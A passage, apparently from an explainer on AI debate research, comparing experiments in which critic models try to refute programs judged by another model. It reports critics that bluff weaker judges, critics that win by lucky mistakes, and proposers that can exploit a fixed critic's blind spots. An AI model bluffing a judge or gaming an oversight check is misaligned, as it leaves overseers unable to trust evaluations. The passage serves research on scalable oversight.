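The results also varied between problems. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, which the researchers attribute to critics finding inputs on which the program fails. On another problem, even the best critics couldn't find such an input, and optimising them made things worse.

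One of the paper's examples is less reassuring than the paper suggests. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. Two critics tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, where it gives 6. The weaker critic calculated that 6 was right, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic calculated 4 and claimed to have found a counterexample, and the judge lowered the chance to zero.

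The right value is 5. The first step always reaches one neighbour. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The formula and both critics were wrong. The stronger critic won because its mistake happened to contradict the formula, while the weaker critic's mistake agreed with it. A reward based only on the verdict is the same whether a critic wins by such luck or by skill.

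### Why the results differ

Comparisons within a single experiment give the best clues, because fewer things change at once. In Kenton and colleagues' work, removing the word limit let the same critic dominate the same judge. Weakening the judge turned a critic that mostly found gaps into one that mostly bluffed. So the same debaters working on the same problems can produce either kind of result, depending on the rules and the strength of the judge.

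Both factors were unfavourable in the Qwen experiment. The judge was a small model, and the critic could make long speeches and, in the longer game, save its attack for a final turn that nobody could answer. Giving the critic the last word doesn't always cause failure, since it also spoke last in the successful Gemini runs, but in those runs it had at most 150 words and faced a judge that could work through the mathematics.

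The difficulty of the problems may also matter. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the experimenters restricted how long it could reason. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that always objects has a real mistake to find only 5% of the time, so it gets little practice at finding them. If 70% are correct, it has a real mistake to find 30% of the time. Neither experiment varied difficulty alone, so this explanation remains untested.

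Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic with suitable instructions was enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, when the critic didn't learn during training, the proposer did no better than without a critic. The difference makes sense because best-of-*n* can only choose among solutions the model already writes, and it treats each problem separately, whereas training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem, as it did with the imaginary judges. If the critic never changes, the proposer has thousands of attempts to find something the critic misses.
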